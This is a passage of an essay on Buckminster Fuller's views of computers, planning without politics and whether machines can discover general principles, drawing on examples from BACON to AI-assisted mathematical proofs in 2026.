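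The blogger cjf (2020), an admirer of Fuller, concedes in *Comprehensively Commanded Automation* that biased data and harmful algorithms have turned out to be serious problems. But cjf thinks Fuller was basically right, because nobody today would take on a large problem without a computer. That is a good argument for using computers as tools, but it doesn't support treating them as judges.

### Planning without politics

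In 1945, well before the World Game, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns particular times and places. One person knows that a certain machine is idle, and another that a certain supplier is always late. These facts are special cases in Fuller's sense, and even a faster computer can't use them unless someone enters them.

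In the 1973 talk, Fuller says that someone who learns the relatively few generalized principles will be able to understand what is going on in any special case. That is true of explanation but much less true of planning. Someone who knows the law of the lever can explain how every crowbar works but may still not know where to find one.

The number of possible plans is another problem. If a government can either build or not build each of fifty projects, it has 2⁵⁰ possible plans, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Fuller's halving method would need only fifty questions to choose among them if each answer safely ruled out half of the remaining plans, but often an answer wouldn't. A dam may be worthwhile only if someone also builds the power line, so the planner can't decide on either by itself. Mathematicians can solve many problems of this kind without checking every combination, so the size of the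 calculation is less of an obstacle than the missing facts.

Some of those facts don't exist yet. Fuller makes this point when he imagines Americans in 1810 asking their wisest leaders for a 150-year plan. The leaders would have known nothing of the telegraph, mass-produced steel or electric motors. They would have put the national wealth at three billion dollars, when by his estimate the country would have ten trillion dollars of capital by 1970. Fuller tells the story to show that people underestimate what they can afford, but it is also a reason to be wary of any computed plan that reaches far ahead. He thought a reasonable forecast could cover only about twenty-five years.

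Anker objects instead that Fuller's program was technocratic. Fuller told architecture students that politics would be obsolete by the year 2000, and he hoped popular pressure from World Game players would make governments yield to "computer-indicated, mutually-beneficial world programs". Anker sees in this an elite of designers steering the planet while political argument fades away. He is more convincing about who would be in charge than about the computer's role, which he overstates. He takes Fuller's line about displacing specialists to mean that the computer would ultimately replace human capacity, but Fuller says immediately afterwards that people will recover their comprehensivity.

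In the 1973 talk, Fuller rejects the idea that one person should have the right answer and give everyone else orders. He argues that everyone should have all the information, and that they would then behave like sailors in a storm, who see what needs doing and do it. He had spent part of his youth on islands off Maine where, he says, the fishermen never needed a government.

People on land often want different things, unlike sailors in a storm, who all want the ship to stay afloat. Fuller's answer is that people fight because they believe there isn't enough to go around. If there is plenty for everyone, nobody has to lose, and choosing a plan becomes a technical question that a computer could help settle. His case for planning without politics therefore depends heavily on there being enough for everyone.

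Even with abundance, some choices would not be technical. Fuller measures wealth by how many days ahead a society can support a given number of people. Food for 1,000 people for 30 days and food for 100 people for 300 days both come to 30,000 person-days, so his measure gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, a dam might supply a region with power but flood a valley. A computer can work out the kilowatts and the acres, and the planners can offer everyone in the valley a better house elsewhere, but some will still refuse to leave.

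## Whether machines can discover general principles

Fuller held that only the mind can discover generalized principles, and that a computer imitates only the brain. His position may contain three separate claims:

- Machines cannot discover generalized principles.
- A machine that discovered one would still have no mind.
- People ought to do the comprehensive work.

A machine that discovered a single general principle would refute the claim about discovery. The claim about mind depends largely on what "mind" means, so further discoveries by machines might not settle it. The last claim, about what people should do, depends partly on who does the work better, but someone could think machines do it better and still want people to do it, just as parents want their children to learn arithmetic even though calculators exist.

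### BACON and Kepler's third law

Researchers began testing the claim about discovery while Fuller was alive. In the late 1970s Pat Langley, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. He named it BACON after the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wanted scientists to derive laws from observations. Langley developed later versions with colleagues including Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence.

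BACON had a few simple rules. When a quantity had the same value in every row, the program reported a law. When two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other, and when one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. Each result became a new column, and the program applied the rules again.

The program finds Kepler's third law in three steps. Let D be a planet's average distance from the Sun and P the time it takes to go around, both relative to Earth's. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies D by D/P to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P².

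| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

The last column is nearly constant, which is Kepler's law. The program has to ignore small differences, or Jupiter's 1.001 would keep it from finding the law. Rounding explains part of the excess over 1, but most of it is real. In Newton's theory, the last column is proportional to the Sun's mass plus the planet's, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. So Kepler's law has exceptions, and by Fuller's strict definition neither Kepler nor BACON found a generalized principle. But Fuller used Kepler as an example of the mind at work, so he couldn't fairly hold BACON to the stricter standard.

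The more serious objection is that people had chosen the variables. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that BACON received only the relevant data, already in a convenient form, whereas Kepler had to work out what was relevant. An experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon (1990) partly supports them. Qin and Simon gave students the planetary numbers without saying what they stood for, and a few found the law within about an hour. The arithmetic therefore probably wasn't what took Kepler so many years.

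A later version, BACON.4, could add quantities that weren't in its table. From records of collisions between pairs of objects, it gave each object a number that turned out to be its mass, although people had decided to record collisions. BACON showed that a physical process can get from special cases to a general rule, but not whether a machine could find a rule that nobody already knew.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

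Modern systems learn from far more data, with fewer hints about what matters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on the orbits of simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, which they had used to generate the orbits.

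Anything that learns from a few examples has to guess about the rest, and Vafa and colleagues used this to test the network. They repeatedly retrained it on small artificial datasets consistent with Newton's mechanics and looked at how it extended them. A network that had organized its knowledge around the planets' masses, positions and velocities should tend to base its guesses on them, but this one mostly didn't. They also trained it to report the force on a planet and had another program search for a formula that fit its answers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

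This is the best experimental support for Fuller in the debate. The network had stored a vast number of special cases and could extrapolate from them, but it had not found the principle that connected them.

But the result depends on how people set up the training. Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) with three changes. They represented positions as continuous quantities instead of separate symbols, and they added noise to the training data so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. With these two changes, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit, and it developed an internal representation of the forces, which is closer to Newton's approach.

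A defender of Fuller could fairly say that people had again supplied the crucial idea, because seeing that a planet's next move depends only on its present state takes considerable insight. But the experiment still weakens any claim that such networks can only memorize and extrapolate, since the same kind of network did better under different conditions.

### New results in physics

Recovering a known law is a weak test of discovery, because the designers know what they are looking for. Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Physics-Tailored Machine Learning Reveals Unexpected Physics in Dusty Plasmas* (2025). A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. The team tracked the particles in three dimensions and trained a neural network to infer the forces between them from how they moved.

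Physicists had commonly assumed that the force between two particles fades with distance at a rate that doesn't depend on the particles' size. The forces the network inferred showed that the rate does depend on size. This was a new regularity in nature that nobody had put into the system. But the researchers had built some known physics into the network's design, and they were the ones who noticed that its results contradicted the usual theory. It is hard to say whether the network made the discovery or served as a very good instrument.

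In a second case the machine did more of the generalizing. Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Minus Gluon Tree Amplitudes Are Nonzero*, studied how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter off one another. The physicists had worked out complicated expressions by hand for up to six gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. Going from a few cases to a general rule is the step Fuller reserved for the mind. The formula follows from an existing theory, though, so the model didn't find it by observing nature.

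### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the claim about discovery. Bernhard Riemann proposed his famous hypothesis in 1859, and as Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains, it concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

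and which mathematicians extend to values of s where the sum itself doesn't settle down. Here s is a complex number, so one can picture it as a point on a plane. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of a conventional paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of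 people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted it.

A project from the week before shows the difference between special cases and a general result. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that a team had used Lean to verify the hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸ on the line, which covers roughly 250 million zeros. The verification took 66 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, and 240,000 hours of processor time. Alpöge's proof covers infinitely many zeros in about a quarter as many lines.

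The proof was one of many results. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

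Only a minority of the machines' results are counterexamples, which a fast search can find by testing cases until one breaks a rule. In Fuller's terms, a counterexample is only a special case. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent. djbinder finds about the same share among AI results on the top 300 problems, and a slightly higher share, a quarter, among human results of the past decade.

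There is also some evidence that computers can integrate ideas from different fields, which Fuller thought only people could do. A favorite technique of the mathematician Roman Sauer replaces a curved space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports that OpenAI's model used this technique in two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model didn't invent the technique, which Sauer had already published. But finding an idea in one field that solves a problem in another is what Fuller expected comprehensive thinkers to do.

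### Theorems and principles of nature

Fuller could object that a theorem is not a generalized principle, and the two do differ. A theorem follows logically from stated assumptions, so it has no exceptions wherever those assumptions hold. A principle of nature, such as the law of the lever, depends on observation, so a later observation may contradict it.

Even in mathematics, checking many cases does not prove a general rule. In 1919 George Pólya guessed that, up to any limit from 2 onward, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (For example, 12 has three, since it is 2 × 2 × 3.) The guess is correct for every limit from 2 until 906,150,257, where it first fails. Similarly, people had checked over 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), without ruling out an exception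 further along.

Fuller's definition of a principle allows no exceptions, so a theorem fits it better than Newton's law of gravitation does. Fuller also treated theorems as principles. For example, his rule for how surface and volume grow with length is a theorem of geometry, and nobody established it by measuring objects.

A better reply would be that Riemann made the discovery when he saw the pattern in 1859, and Claude only helped confirm it. This fits Fuller's account of intuition quite well. But it would also mean that mathematicians who prove other people's conjectures aren't using their minds, which is hard to believe. Nor does it cover the gluon case, where a machine also proposed the pattern.

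The claim that machines cannot discover generalized principles is therefore false for mathematics. The evidence is weaker for principles of nature, because people designed the experiments and chose what to measure. But nothing in these cases suggests that a machine couldn't do those steps too.

### Whether the machine would have a mind

Fuller defines mind as what discovers principles, but he also says it is weightless and uniquely human. These claims conflict now that some machines discover principles. If mind is whatever discovers principles, then those machines have one, or at least share in one. If only humans have minds, then something other than a mind can discover principles, and Fuller can't infer from Newton's discoveries that Newton had a weightless mind.

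Fuller's defenders could add a requirement, such as understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In *Artificial intelligence and scholastic epistemology*, Grygiel (2005) agrees but thinks that Searle never explained why handling symbols is separate from understanding their meaning. He looks for the explanation in an essay that starts from Fuller.

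In the essay "Reasoning and Computers", the American philosopher Frederick Wilhelmsen accepts Fuller's view that computers can replace people at differentiation but not at integration, and tries to give it a firmer basis. Wilhelmsen was a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. The essay appears in *Being and Knowing*, a 1991 collection mostly of his earlier journal articles.

As Grygiel explains it, Wilhelmsen treats differentiation as analysis, in which the starting point already implies the conclusion. Sherlock Holmes does analysis when he works out from a pocket watch that Watson's brother drank, and so does a chess program, whose choices follow from the rules and values its programmers gave it. Integration joins two premises into something that neither contains. According to Wilhelmsen, a program can represent the premises and their logical relations, but not the act of affirming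 the conclusion, because that act isn't another idea. He concludes that no machine can perform it.

On this view, computers integrate only by accident. Fuller's example in *Utopia or Oblivion* is a computer that plays checkers and backgammon at the same time. Checkers is simpler, so the two programs run at different speeds and sometimes need the computer at the same moment. The computer must then put one move first, though neither game has a rule for choosing which. The result is like Aristotle's example of chance, in which a man goes to the market on other business and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

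An unplanned result can still be a discovery. Alexander Fleming didn't plan for mold to land on his bacteria in 1928, and Fuller's story about the lever begins with a man who happens to step on the right log. These accidents led to discoveries because people noticed them and tried them again. The computer with two games does neither, so Wilhelmsen is right about that example. Other systems, however, may produce ideas by chance but use a test to select which ones to keep. BACON kept a combination when its values stayed constant, and a system that writes proofs can keep the steps that pass the checker.

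Wilhelmsen's idea of analysis is also too broad. Every proof in Lean follows from its starting assumptions by fixed rules, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as analysis, as would any proof that a human mathematician has written out in full. Wilhelmsen could reply that the human also affirms the theorem and perhaps a machine doesn't, but then the difference lies in an inner act that doesn't show in the result. Grygiel concedes that experiments can do little to test an argument of this kind. Machines may lack a mind in this sense, but we can't determine that from their discoveries.

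### Choosing what is worth discovering

People chose nearly all the problems in these cases. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems, and physicists decided to study a dusty plasma. Fuller thought that only humans could foresee what machines should do next, and there is some evidence for a weaker version of this claim.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Flipping a coin for each pair would usually give a score between 40 and 60 percent, so the model did little better than chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

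So models became much better at proving theorems in 2026 without any sign of progress on this test. However, the test covers only one field, and it measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. To find out which proposal in a pair was better, someone would have to carry out both.

The case for leaving comprehensive work to people rests partly on the ideas they develop while doing it, as well as on who does it better. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) made this point about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Tao wrote in early September, five days before OpenAI announced a solution, that the answer would barely affect weather forecasting. People valued the problem more for the ideas they hoped to develop while solving it, and Tao worried that an AI solution could spoil it "as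 a source of further advances".

The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme example. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why. They are like someone who can recite the law of the lever without understanding it, which Fuller considered the work of the brain alone.

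Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston on what is missing: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that understanding also has practical value, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them for all sorts of other things. But he adds that this gives people no reason to keep human understanding central if they are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

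In *After Math*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. djbinder points out that Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, but once someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, nobody else can be the first to prove it, though people can still try to understand it.

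Fuller's lifelong fellowships could fund human understanding for its own sake, but he expected the fellows' rare breakthroughs to cover the cost. If machines make most of the breakthroughs, his financial argument fails, and taxpayers would have to decide whether to pay for the fellowships anyway.
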